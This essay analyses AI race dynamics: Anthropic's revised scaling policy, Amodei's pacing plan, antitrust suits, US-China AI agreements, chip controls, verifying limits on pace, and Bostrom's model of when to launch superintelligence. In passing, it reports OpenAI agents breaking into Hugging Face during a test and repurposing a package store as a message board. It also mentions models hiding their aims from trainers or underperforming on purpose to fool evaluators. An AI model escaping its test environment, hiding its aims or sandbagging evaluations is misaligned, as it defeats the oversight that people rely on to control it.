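Competition was not the only reason. Anthropic also found that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed one of its thresholds, and that Washington had little interest in safety. Some of its planned safeguards may be impossible for any company to build alone. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND says that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. A company with no competitors would still have had trouble testing its models and protecting them from these hackers.

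The old promise was also weaker than it sounded. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee points out that earlier versions of the policy already warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. Anthropic fears a race in which careful developers stop and careless ones carry on. It says this has not yet happened, but it changed its rules because it expected such a race.

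Anthropic's argument differs slightly from the one in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a team cuts corners because it wants to win. Anthropic says it has to keep up so that a careful developer remains at the frontier. That could be right, but only if the company is more careful than the developers who would overtake it. Under the new rules, Anthropic still promises to follow its recommendations for the industry in some situations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too.

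Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed down before the year was over, even though Amodei and Demis Hassabis had been suggesting that no company could do so without regulation. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and work on its next-generation model, Astra, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. OpenAI paused training and evaluation more widely in September and later cancelled a planned release. Anthropic's six-week delay followed in November. No law or binding agreement required these steps, and the companies' rivals were close behind.

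These decisions refute the claim that competition makes slowing down impossible, but they don't show that competition has no effect on safety. The delays were short, and OpenAI's came after an accident that had embarrassed it, when carrying on as before could also have driven away customers and invited regulation. Competition can reduce caution without eliminating it, as in the two-team model, where the competitors keep half their precautions. It is impossible to know how much competition mattered because nobody can observe how long OpenAI would have paused without competitors.

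### The race to the top

Amodei believes that competition can also make developers more careful. In his view, the danger from AI depends on the choices of the people who build and govern it, so the chance of disaster is not fixed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and market pressure leads the others to copy it. Many people have joined Anthropic because of such a practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

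There is some evidence for this. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. Some companies also added filters to block help with biological weapons, and California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. This evidence comes from Anthropic's own account of its influence, and the other companies might have taken some of these steps anyway.

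The practices that spread were also fairly cheap. Anthropic says that its present safeguards came at a reasonable cost but that stricter ones may not. It gave up its promise to pause, which was potentially the most expensive part of its policy. Competition probably rewards precautions that outsiders can see. A customer can check whether a chatbot refuses to help make a weapon, but not whether an unreleased model is hiding its aims from the people who train it.

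Even so, the race to the top could reduce the danger a great deal without being stronger than the race to the bottom. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, precautions only slow a team down. Suppose they also attract staff and customers, which makes up for half of the lost speed. The score is then c − s/2, which ranks the teams in the same order as 2c − s, so the effect is the same as doubling µ. With two teams and e at 1, the chance of disaster falls from 67 to 42 per cent if all capabilities are known, and from 50 per cent to zero if none are.

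Amodei admits that his strategy has a drawback. A company has more influence on others when it leads, but leading also speeds up the whole field. If Anthropic's success makes every developer more careful but also gives them all less time, it could increase or reduce the overall danger.

### Competition between companies

If China gave up advanced AI tomorrow, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI would still compete for the same customers, researchers and investors. As a rough illustration, if these four and one Chinese developer are the five teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, with µ and enmity (e) set to 1 and no team's capability known, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. It falls to 75 per cent without the Chinese developer, and to 50 per cent if the Chinese developer stays and the four American companies act as one team. The model assumes the same enmity between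 every pair of teams. Ending the foreign rivalry would matter more if American developers feared a Chinese victory much more than a victory by one another. Still, anyone who blames China for all the haste has to explain why these companies would stop hurrying without it.

American law makes it difficult for competing AI companies to act together. The Sherman Act, the main federal competition law, restricts agreements between competitors. Holland & Knight, a law firm, warns that a court could treat a joint slow-down as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection.

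The first challenge came on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slow-down, when four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the four companies. They argue that the chief executives' public statements amounted to an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own for safety, but they object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

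In the two-team example, a team that restores its precautions alone ends up worse off, but both teams gain if they restore them together. Still, there are good reasons to distrust an agreement that competitors write for themselves, since the leading companies could set a pace that suited them and make it harder for newcomers to catch up. When they asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from competition law, the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Altman has said that OpenAI does not have to wait for an exemption to start work on making AI safer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

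A law that applied to every developer would avoid much of this difficulty, because the companies wouldn't have to agree among themselves. If a law made both teams in the example keep s at 1, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would rise from 0.25 back to 0.5. A company can therefore consistently ask for a rule it would not follow alone. Its motives may still be mixed, since a large company can bear the cost of complying more easily than a new one. Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens.

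Amodei's proposals of November 2026 for such a law include compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. The legislature could fairly easily require a testing period or an audit, but it could not require a particular level of s, the system's actual safety, because nobody can yet measure that reliably. A company that has to test a model for 60 days can choose easy tests, and it has a reason to if a rival is close behind. This is partly why Amodei also wants the law to place outside evaluators inside the companies, where they could see which tests a developer chose not to run.

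## Competing and cooperating on safety at the same time

No American law could make Chinese developers more careful. That would require the United States and China to agree on safety while they continued to compete. The United States and the Soviet Union once did this during a far more hostile rivalry.

### The test ban of 1963

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Less than a year earlier, Soviet missiles in Cuba had brought the two superpowers close to war. They still distrusted each other and kept building nuclear weapons after the treaty was signed.

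Their negotiators had started in 1958 with a bigger aim, a ban on all tests. Underground tests were the obstacle, because a small underground explosion could look like an earthquake on the instruments of the time. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but Soviet leaders regarded inspectors as spies. By early 1963 the Soviets were offering two or three visits a year and the Americans were asking for seven, and they never agreed on a number.

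The negotiators of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty got around a dispute over inspectors by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. An explosion in the air scatters radioactive debris that aircraft and ground stations can detect far from the country responsible, so each side could check on the other from outside its borders. With inspectors no longer in dispute, the negotiators in Moscow finished in less than two weeks.

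Both sides also had a reason to want the ban. Scientists had found radioactive strontium in milk and in children's teeth, and the wind carried it across borders no matter whose bomb it came from. The ban also required both sides to give up fairly little, since each had just completed a long series of tests and could continue testing underground. America's military chiefs insisted on continued underground testing before they would support the treaty.

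Fallout declined sharply after the test ban treaty, but the arms race continued, and the United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. The treaty is therefore a good precedent for removing a shared danger from a competition, but not for slowing the competition down. China, which did not yet have a bomb, refused to sign and called the treaty a fraud that protected the nuclear powers' monopoly. It exploded its first bomb in the open air in October 1964.

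### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, America and China agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The Korea Times opinion article *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) presents this agreement as a model for AI safety because it addressed a shared concern without trying to end the rivalry. But the promise was also easy to make, since neither government had much reason to want AI in control of its nuclear weapons.

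The next agreement came in September 2026, when Xi visited the White House. The two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. It was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

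A warning channel between governments works only as fast as companies notice and report what their systems are doing. OpenAI took nine days to connect the Hugging Face break-in with its own agents. If the agents had broken into a Chinese bank instead, American officials could not have told Beijing during those nine days that the attack was an accident, because they wouldn't have known.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against "illusions" about their differences, as The Straits Times reports in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

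Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. In the Chinese state news agency's account, Xi spoke more generally of preventing security risks and ensuring that AI "remains under human control". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes both accounts.

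Trump talked afterwards of "joint guardrails" and said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as Frudd reports in *Bessent* (2026). He ruled out regulations that would destroy trillions of dollars of value, and has also said that America opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

None of the announced agreements limits how fast either country may improve its AI, how much computing power it may use or how capable its models may become.

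When an interviewer asked how America could work with China on military AI and still win the race, Bessent answered that these were "two very different" things. He said America had to stay ahead, but the rule about human involvement had "nothing to do with competition". He was only partly right that policy can separate the two. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. An army that waits for a human gives up some of that speed, so a strict rule would affect the military competition.

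The present rule restricts the two armies less because nobody has publicly defined a "major" action or said how carefully a person must examine a machine's recommendation. Liao fears that without clear limits, commanders under pressure will come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. Meanwhile, neither army seems to be holding back. In September Pete Hegseth, the American Secretary of War, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

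Even a strict rule about military decisions would leave most technical risk in place. It would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face while taking a test. The exchange of testing methods, if it happens, is more relevant to that danger.

### Amodei's three steps and five principles

Amodei wants the limit on pace that the two governments have so far avoided. In the first step of his September plan, each frontier company would let outside evaluators, such as METR, work inside it with much the same access as employees. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and help judge the alignment of its models. They would also look at how the company trains its models, since problems that arose during training may not be visible in the finished model. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and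 considers them the key to verifying any promise about pace. Anthropic committed to this step immediately.

The second step is for companies in democracies to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need help from their governments, partly because of competition law. In the third step, democratic governments try to reach whatever agreement they can with authoritarian ones. Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in order, and he expects some to be much harder than others. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he briefly considers a worldwide pause and a global standards body, but he calls agreement on the pause "unlikely" and admits that giving the body "real teeth" would be hard.

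On 30 November he added five principles for an American law, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes. Frontier companies would have to assess a model's risks when they begin training it, when they start using it internally and when they release it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of control, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use. The law would also require embedded evaluators.

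The other two principles concern pace. One is the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend and which would not apply to safety work. The other would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. He proposes no specific levels and would leave a qualified agency to set them.

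Some members of Congress think this is too weak. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence with Senator Bernie Sanders, responded that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). Amodei rejects a halt partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the technology first. His third step, which he restates in the November essay, is therefore for America to seek agreement with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

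### How chip controls gain time

Amodei regards those controls as part of the slow-down. TechRadar quotes him as writing that keeping the lead over autocracies "as large as possible" gives democracies the breathing room they need. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants the controls to cover both advanced chips and the machines that make them. In November he endorsed three bills in Congress, including one on chip security.

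Chip controls gain time by slowing the country that is behind. A Chinese company that cannot buy the best chips has to use more of the worse ones, rent computing power abroad or wait. Suppose China is seven months' worth of progress behind and would normally move as fast as America does today, but stricter controls would cut its speed by, say, a fifth. The table shows how long China would take to catch up if only America slowed down.

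| American pace, compared with today | China at full speed | China a fifth slower |
|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters | 28 months | 140 months |
| Half | 14 months | 23 months |
| Stopped | 7 months | 9 months |

If America slows to three-quarters of its present pace and China keeps its speed, America loses a quarter of a month of its lead every month. If controls slow China by a fifth, that loss falls to a twentieth of a month. Controls therefore help most when America slows only mildly. They would extend the time America could stop completely before losing its lead by only about two months, which may be one reason why Amodei pairs them with pacing and rejects a pause. The table doesn't account for what China learns by copying American models, so China's progress could slow when America's does.

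The controls also have drawbacks. The most advanced chip that China can currently buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, which is in the company's second tier. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own chips, though he thinks it is probably many years behind. If China is closer than he thinks, the controls will gain less time than Amodei hopes, and they will have given China a strong reason to stop depending on American suppliers.

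### The Chinese reply

Four days after Amodei's September essay, the state-owned Global Times ran a response from several Chinese commentators. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, reports their view that Amodei and the officials who oppose him both want to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that a country that finds it harder to keep its lead wants everyone else to slow down. He predicted that no American company would actually slow down. Li Yong, a trade researcher, thought the talk of runaway AI was an excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming advantage.

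Ma's prediction was wrong, since Anthropic has delayed its next model and OpenAI has paused training. His claim about the lead is better supported, because Amodei says openly that he wants to keep it. But someone who sincerely feared both China and losing control of AI would propose much the same plan as someone who only wanted to hold China back, so Chinese readers can't easily tell which motive is behind the plan.

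Americans suspect China of the same thing. NIPP, a national security think tank, warns that China gains by slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up. The two suspicions can't both be right about the same slow-down, because each side is imagining one that only it would observe.

The Chinese government has been less dismissive than the commentators. Asked about the slow-down, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" but also called for joint work on AI that benefits everyone. Two months later Xi talked to Trump about keeping AI under human control. Beijing seems willing to discuss safety, but not as part of an American plan to stay ahead.

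Whether a limit would keep China behind depends on what it limits. If both countries agreed to halve their pace of development, China would need 14 months instead of seven to reach America's current level. If they agreed instead on a ceiling, as Jakub Pachocki suggested for developers, America would reach it first and wait, and China would catch up seven months later at its present speed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a draft treaty, lists this loss of America's technological lead among the treaty's disadvantages but recommends the treaty anyway, arguing that racing is more dangerous.

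The plan to protect the lead conflicts with the wish for an agreement. Combining a speed limit with chip controls would mean asking China to stay behind and accept restrictions designed to keep it there. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, Lorenzo Falcucci argues that it is unrealistic to call a country a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate. He cites a study in which describing an adversary negatively made the public more reluctant to cooperate against common threats. He concedes that the study did not cover political leaders, who make the decisions, and that Amodei's case for controls may be sound. He advises talking more about what both countries stand to lose.

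But the American lead could also make China more willing to agree. A country that expects to catch up soon has little reason to accept a limit on speed. If chip controls convinced Beijing that it would fall further behind without an agreement, a limit on both countries would become more attractive. Washington could also offer to relax the controls in return for a verified limit. Amodei's plan rules out that offer, since relaxed controls would let China speed up if the agreement collapsed. He wants the controls to stay in place whatever happens in the talks, which leaves unclear what China would gain from accepting a limit, apart from protection against an American accident.

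Both sides of this argument can cite the test ban. The Soviet Union signed in 1963 with far fewer warheads than America had, so a large lead doesn't make agreement impossible. But the treaty left the Soviet Union free to catch up, and China refused to sign because it feared being shut out. Similarly, new chip restrictions in November 2026 did not stop Xi from meeting Trump three days later and discussing safety, but what they agreed to would not have kept China behind.

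James Cameron, a historian of nuclear arms control, concludes from the superpowers' experience that today's leaders should make arms control part of a wider political accommodation. If he is right, Bessent's "two very different" components will become harder to keep apart as agreements become more demanding. Governments can maintain a hotline despite almost any hostility between them, but a promise to go slower would probably require each to have some confidence that the other was not planning to use the time against it.

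### Safety knowledge that rivals can share

Less demanding cooperation still requires someone to decide which knowledge to share. In the 1960s, American officials let the Soviet Union know about coded locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The locks could help protect American cities from an unauthorised Soviet launch without making Soviet bombs more powerful. AI developers would like to find more knowledge that makes a rival's systems safer without making them more capable.

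Bucknall, Siddiqui, Thurnherr and colleagues (2025) considered the risks of each kind of joint safety research in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* Such research might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. They concluded that verification methods and shared protocols (agreed procedures for handling AI safely) may be suitable areas for cooperation between rivals.

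Competitors can cooperate on protocols because a developer can describe a procedure without revealing the model it applies to. Two companies can agree on when to stop a test, whom to tell about an escape and how to cut agents off from the internet without either learning how the other trains its systems. The Korea Times notes that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set capability levels that call for extra caution, but have no common benchmark. Agreeing on one would help both countries understand each other's warnings.

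Laboratories can often share accident reports for the same reason. OpenAI published an account of how its agents turned a store of software packages into a message board. The account would help a Chinese laboratory look for the same behavior in its own systems, but it contains little about how to build a better model.

Tests are harder to share. A government can safely explain how it organises a test for biological risks, but the questions may show which steps in making a weapon are hard, and the answers may show how to do them. A rival could also train its models on shared questions so that they passed without being any safer. The exchange that Bessent described could therefore cover the general method but would have to stop short of the actual test.

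Alignment research is the hardest safety research to separate from commercial work, because a model that does what its makers intend is also a better product. Researchers concerned about safety helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers that score well. The same technique made ChatGPT useful enough to sell. A government that withheld every method with commercial value would withhold some of the most important safety research, including methods that would make a Chinese system less likely to escape and attack American computers.

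Whether America should share a method for making AI systems more obedient depends partly on what the danger is. If the main fear is that China will misuse obedient systems, America should be reluctant to share it. America has much more reason to share if the greater worry is that nobody will control China's systems. Someone who holds both fears, as Amodei does, has to weigh them for each method.

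Verification research is unusually well suited to cooperation between rivals, because a verification method works only if both sides trust it. A country that developed one in secret would have to reveal it before its rival could accept the results.

### Checking a limit on pace

The 1963 test ban worked without inspectors because a nuclear explosion in the air leaves traces that other countries can collect. Training an AI model leaves few traces outside the data centre. Satellites can spot a large data centre, and it uses as much electricity as a town, but it looks the same from outside whether its chips are used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. An AI agreement would therefore be hard to verify, as was the ban on underground tests that the superpowers failed to agree on in 1963.

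The draft treaty of 2025 would limit how much computation can be used to train a model. Inspectors would keep track of AI chips and check what their owners used them for. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit worked out how such a check might operate. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model in its memory for inspectors to retrieve later. The developer keeps a record of the training run that is detailed enough to prove which run produced the snapshot and how large that run was. Inspectors also track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build up a large secret stock.

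The world of 2026 differs in serious ways from the one this design requires. Chipmakers did not design existing chips to keep such records, so inspectors would have to find and monitor those chips in other ways. When a few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, inspectors can learn a lot from those companies' sales. As China builds its own chips, inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories. Export controls that push China towards making its own chips may therefore gain time now but make a later agreement harder to check.

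A cap on computation would also not stop AI capability from rising, because better methods let developers build a stronger model with the same number of chips. The draft treaty would therefore ban some research too, but research is much harder to monitor than a data centre. NIPP goes further and considers the whole approach mistaken, because arms control counts weapons and caps their number, while AI is a general-purpose technology that depends on chips, factories, energy and skilled people. This is a strong objection to treating AI models like missiles, but a weaker one to counting the largest collections of chips, which are expensive and few.

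Amodei's thresholds concern what a model can do, which is closer to what people fear. But checking them requires testing the model, which is harder for an outsider than counting chips. A developer could show inspectors an older model and hide the new one, or the model might perform badly on purpose. The waiting period is also hard to verify, because inspectors would have to know when a company finished training a model and what its researchers did with it afterwards. Only someone with access to the company's internal systems could find out.

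The early experience with embedded evaluators is mixed. Anthropic has begun working with them, and OpenAI made a similar commitment. But the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories are not giving them the full access of an employee, partly because they have intellectual property to hide. These evaluators come from the same country as the companies and mostly sympathise with their aims. Anthropic would have far more to hide from a Chinese inspector, as would Alibaba from an American one. The draft treaty also lists leaks of sensitive information among its drawbacks.

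Verification only has to catch serious violations before they change who is ahead. Suppose both countries have agreed to go at half speed, and China secretly continues at full speed. It gains half a month of progress on America each month. If inspectors need six months to notice, America's lead shrinks from seven months' worth of progress to four, so it could respond while still ahead. If America cheated for six months, China would be ten months' worth of progress behind instead of seven. Because China has no lead to protect it, it may well demand stricter inspections than America needs.

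Few countries are essential to an AI safety agreement. The United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15 per cent, according to The Korea Times, so an agreement between them would cover about 90 per cent. The Quincy Institute describes a similar arrangement in the cold war, when American and Soviet limits on arsenals could leave out other nuclear powers because their forces were much smaller. A two-country agreement on AI would work only while training a dangerous model took an enormous number of chips. If training methods kept improving, fewer chips would be needed, and smaller countries and companies would eventually have to join.

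The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* calls for verification that can function "during periods of rivalry and low trust", and for the United Nations to begin work on it before the next major leap in capability. Washington and Beijing have not announced any provision for inspectors, chip records or a common measure of pace. Outside evaluators could start with the easier task of checking whether Anthropic keeps to its 14-day waiting period. If they can do this without learning how Anthropic trains its models, inspectors from a rival country might be able to use the same method.

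## The case for slowing down when there is no rival

A company with no competitors could pause without inspectors and without anyone overtaking it. It would still have to decide how long to wait, because a superintelligence might cure diseases that kill people every day and help prevent wars and epidemics.

Bostrom tries to work out how long it would be best to wait before building superintelligence, as if one person could set the date. His calculation counts only people alive today, and much of the disagreement about it comes from that choice. Most of the rest is about how much safer AI would become during the wait, which nobody has measured.

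### Life expectancy with and without superintelligence

The simplest version compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. The average person alive today can expect about 40 more years. Bostrom assumes that with a superintelligence's help, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. Only about 0.07 per cent of healthy people of that age die each year, and someone who faced that risk for ever would live about 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

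(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. Bostrom considers 1,400 years a cautious figure, since a superintelligence might also prevent many accidents and infections. But the 97 per cent limit depends on a very large gain in life expectancy. If people could expect 60 years after the launch instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where Bostrom also posted the paper, thought this unlikely. Suppose only one person in ten got it and the rest still had 40 years left. The average after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the limit would fall to 77 per cent. The other nine would gain nothing, so on a purely selfish calculation they should not accept any risk.

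A launch in ten years may be much safer than one today, so Bostrom next lets the risk fall by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances. Until the launch, 2.5 per cent of people die each year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 40 years. These are some of the waiting times that maximise life expectancy in Bostrom's model:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
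|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years in place of the 31, a slip that a commenter found by rerunning the formula.)

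Most of these waits are shorter than ten years. A long wait is unnecessary if safety improves very fast, and if it improves very slowly, people would die in the meantime for little extra safety. Long waits make sense only when the risk is very high and falls slowly but steadily.

The best wait also depends on other assumptions. For a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, the table gives eight months. If people value each later year 3 per cent less than the one before, the centuries after the launch count for less and the best wait rises to 2.6 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, it is best to launch immediately. Bostrom then adds risk aversion, since few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately, and the best wait becomes 1.1 years.

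Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers have AGI to study and to help them. He predicts very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to speed up until AGI exists and then pause for a few months or years. But he assumes this burst of progress and has no evidence of its size. If unfinished systems can already break out of their test environments, as OpenAI's agents did, some of the safety work has to come earlier.

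### A rule for when to stop waiting

A simplified version of the model shows more clearly where the answers come from. It ignores the small risk of dying after a successful launch and treats the years before launch as negligible beside the centuries after it, so only the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch matters. Here p is the risk of dying from a launch today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, and m is the yearly chance of dying while waiting.

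Waiting another year lowers the launch risk by about r × p. It costs about m × (1 − p), because a loss during the wait makes a difference only if the launch would have succeeded. Waiting is worthwhile while the gain is larger than the cost, and it stops being worthwhile when rp = m(1 − p), or

p = m / (m + r)

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk starts at 30 per cent and falls by about 18 per cent a year (r = 0.2). With Bostrom's m of 0.025, the rule is to launch once the risk has fallen to 11 per cent (0.025 ÷ 0.225), which takes about five years. His full formula gives 5.1 years.

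Now suppose we count only threats to humanity as a whole, and the yearly chance of extinction from causes other than AI is one in 10,000 (also an invented figure). Then m is 0.0001, and the launch has to wait about 32 years, until the risk falls to 0.05 per cent.

| Length of wait | Risk at launch | Chance that a person alive today survives the wait and the launch | Chance that humanity does |
|---|---|---|---|
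| None | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| 5 years | 11% | 79% | 89% |
| 10 years | 4% | 75% | 96% |
| 32 years | 0.05% | 45% | 99.6% |

A decision-maker who waited 32 years instead of five would make extinction very unlikely, but more than half of the people alive at the start would miss the benefits.

### Whose future counts

On a person-affecting view, only the interests of people who already exist matter. Someone who dies of cancer during the wait loses everything a superintelligence could have given them, just as they would if the launch killed everyone. The five-year wait is based on this view. On an impersonal view, everyone who might live in the future matters too. The cancer death is still a loss, but other people can enjoy humanity's long future. Only an event that ends humanity destroys that future, so m is tiny and the wait is long.

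Bostrom is better known for the impersonal view. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), as he recalls in the new paper, he argued that even a very long delay to technology can be worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction. Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years after a successful launch. Postponing the launch by 1,000 years would lose a millionth of that future, so the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in a million.

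The wait stays fairly long even if the assumed extinction rate changes a lot. If causes other than AI had a one in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, the rule would give a wait of about 20 years. At one in 100, the wait would still be nine years.

Most people probably don't hold either view in its pure form. One commenter called counting only the living as poor a basis for public decisions as a sociopath's outlook, and pointed out that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on today's citizens and often leave debts to later ones. Another commenter cited research by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked in the plainest terms did not find human extinction uniquely bad. But someone can care far more about their own children than about people in the year 3000 and still be appalled at the thought of nobody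 being alive by then.

Even a modest concern for later generations lengthens the wait considerably. The commenter who found the slip in Bostrom's table also reran the model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone born later. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. The longer wait would cut the risk at launch from about 19 per cent to 6, and their life expectancy from about 1,120 years to 1,008. In every case the commenter tried, the launch came at least four years later than in Bostrom's table.

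This seems the most useful criticism of the model, because people can accept it without choosing between the two moral views. Life expectancy changes slowly near its maximum, so people can wait well past the date that is best for them personally without losing much. In the illustration above, if people wait ten years instead of five, a living person loses four percentage points and humanity gains seven.

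People alive today also have different interests. By the simplified rule, an 80-year-old with about eight years left should want to launch immediately at a 30 per cent risk, while a 20-year-old with 60 years left should want to wait nearly seven years. Bostrom thinks a society that gives priority to the worst-off should launch sooner than his main results suggest, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

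He considers an opposing view, that a life is full at about 70 and later years add little. He rejects it, partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, but it doesn't show how much anyone would risk for another thousand years.

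### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2024) examined a similar choice. In his model, as Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but has the same chance of causing extinction every year. If that chance were 1 per cent, the risk of extinction over 40 years would be about 33 per cent.

The best time to stop depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. If doubling an already high income hardly improves life, the planner should stop early, because continuing would risk a comfortable life for little gain. If AI also lowers death rates, the planner should accept much more risk, because rich people still value extra years of life even when extra money matters little to them.

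In both models, the case for haste therefore rests mainly on the assumption that AI will lengthen lives. Someone who expects AI to make people richer but not much healthier has a far weaker reason to hurry.

### Preferences and consent

Haggstrom objects that Bostrom mostly counts how well people's lives go and takes little account of what they want. He doubts that an average person would accept a 95 per cent, 20 per cent or even 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and expects them to find the question absurd. One could reply that people misjudge their own interests, but he considers it a kind of paternalism to overrule them on that ground, and thinks such paternalism is hard to justify when it means accepting a near-certain catastrophe.

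He also complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds a superintelligence.

Jan Kulveit made a related criticism on LessWrong, that in ordinary surgery the patient decides, but in Bostrom's version a planner seems to choose the date for the patient. Bostrom answered that one can work out the odds of an operation without taking the decision away from the patient. He agreed that people care about their children, which is a reason to wait, but added that they also care about their parents, which is a reason to hurry. He also said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, though it might be part of a better view.

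These replies show that Bostrom wasn't proposing to decide for everyone, but the problem remains that a majority, given the choice, might refuse the odds that are optimal under his model.

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his formulas could also stand for the share of humanity that a launch would be expected to kill. A commenter responded by imagining a launch that was certain to kill 97 per cent of people and let the other 3 per cent live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find this monstrous. Yet the life expectancy is the same as with a 97 per cent chance that everybody dies, and anyone who cares about later generations should prefer the launch that leaves survivors. Bostrom replied that the 97 per cent limit is only the point up to which a launch raises life expectancy, and that he did not mean such a risk was acceptable. He also thought that killing a random part of the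 population might be different from letting technology advance, even if the consequences were equal.

### Lives lost to delay

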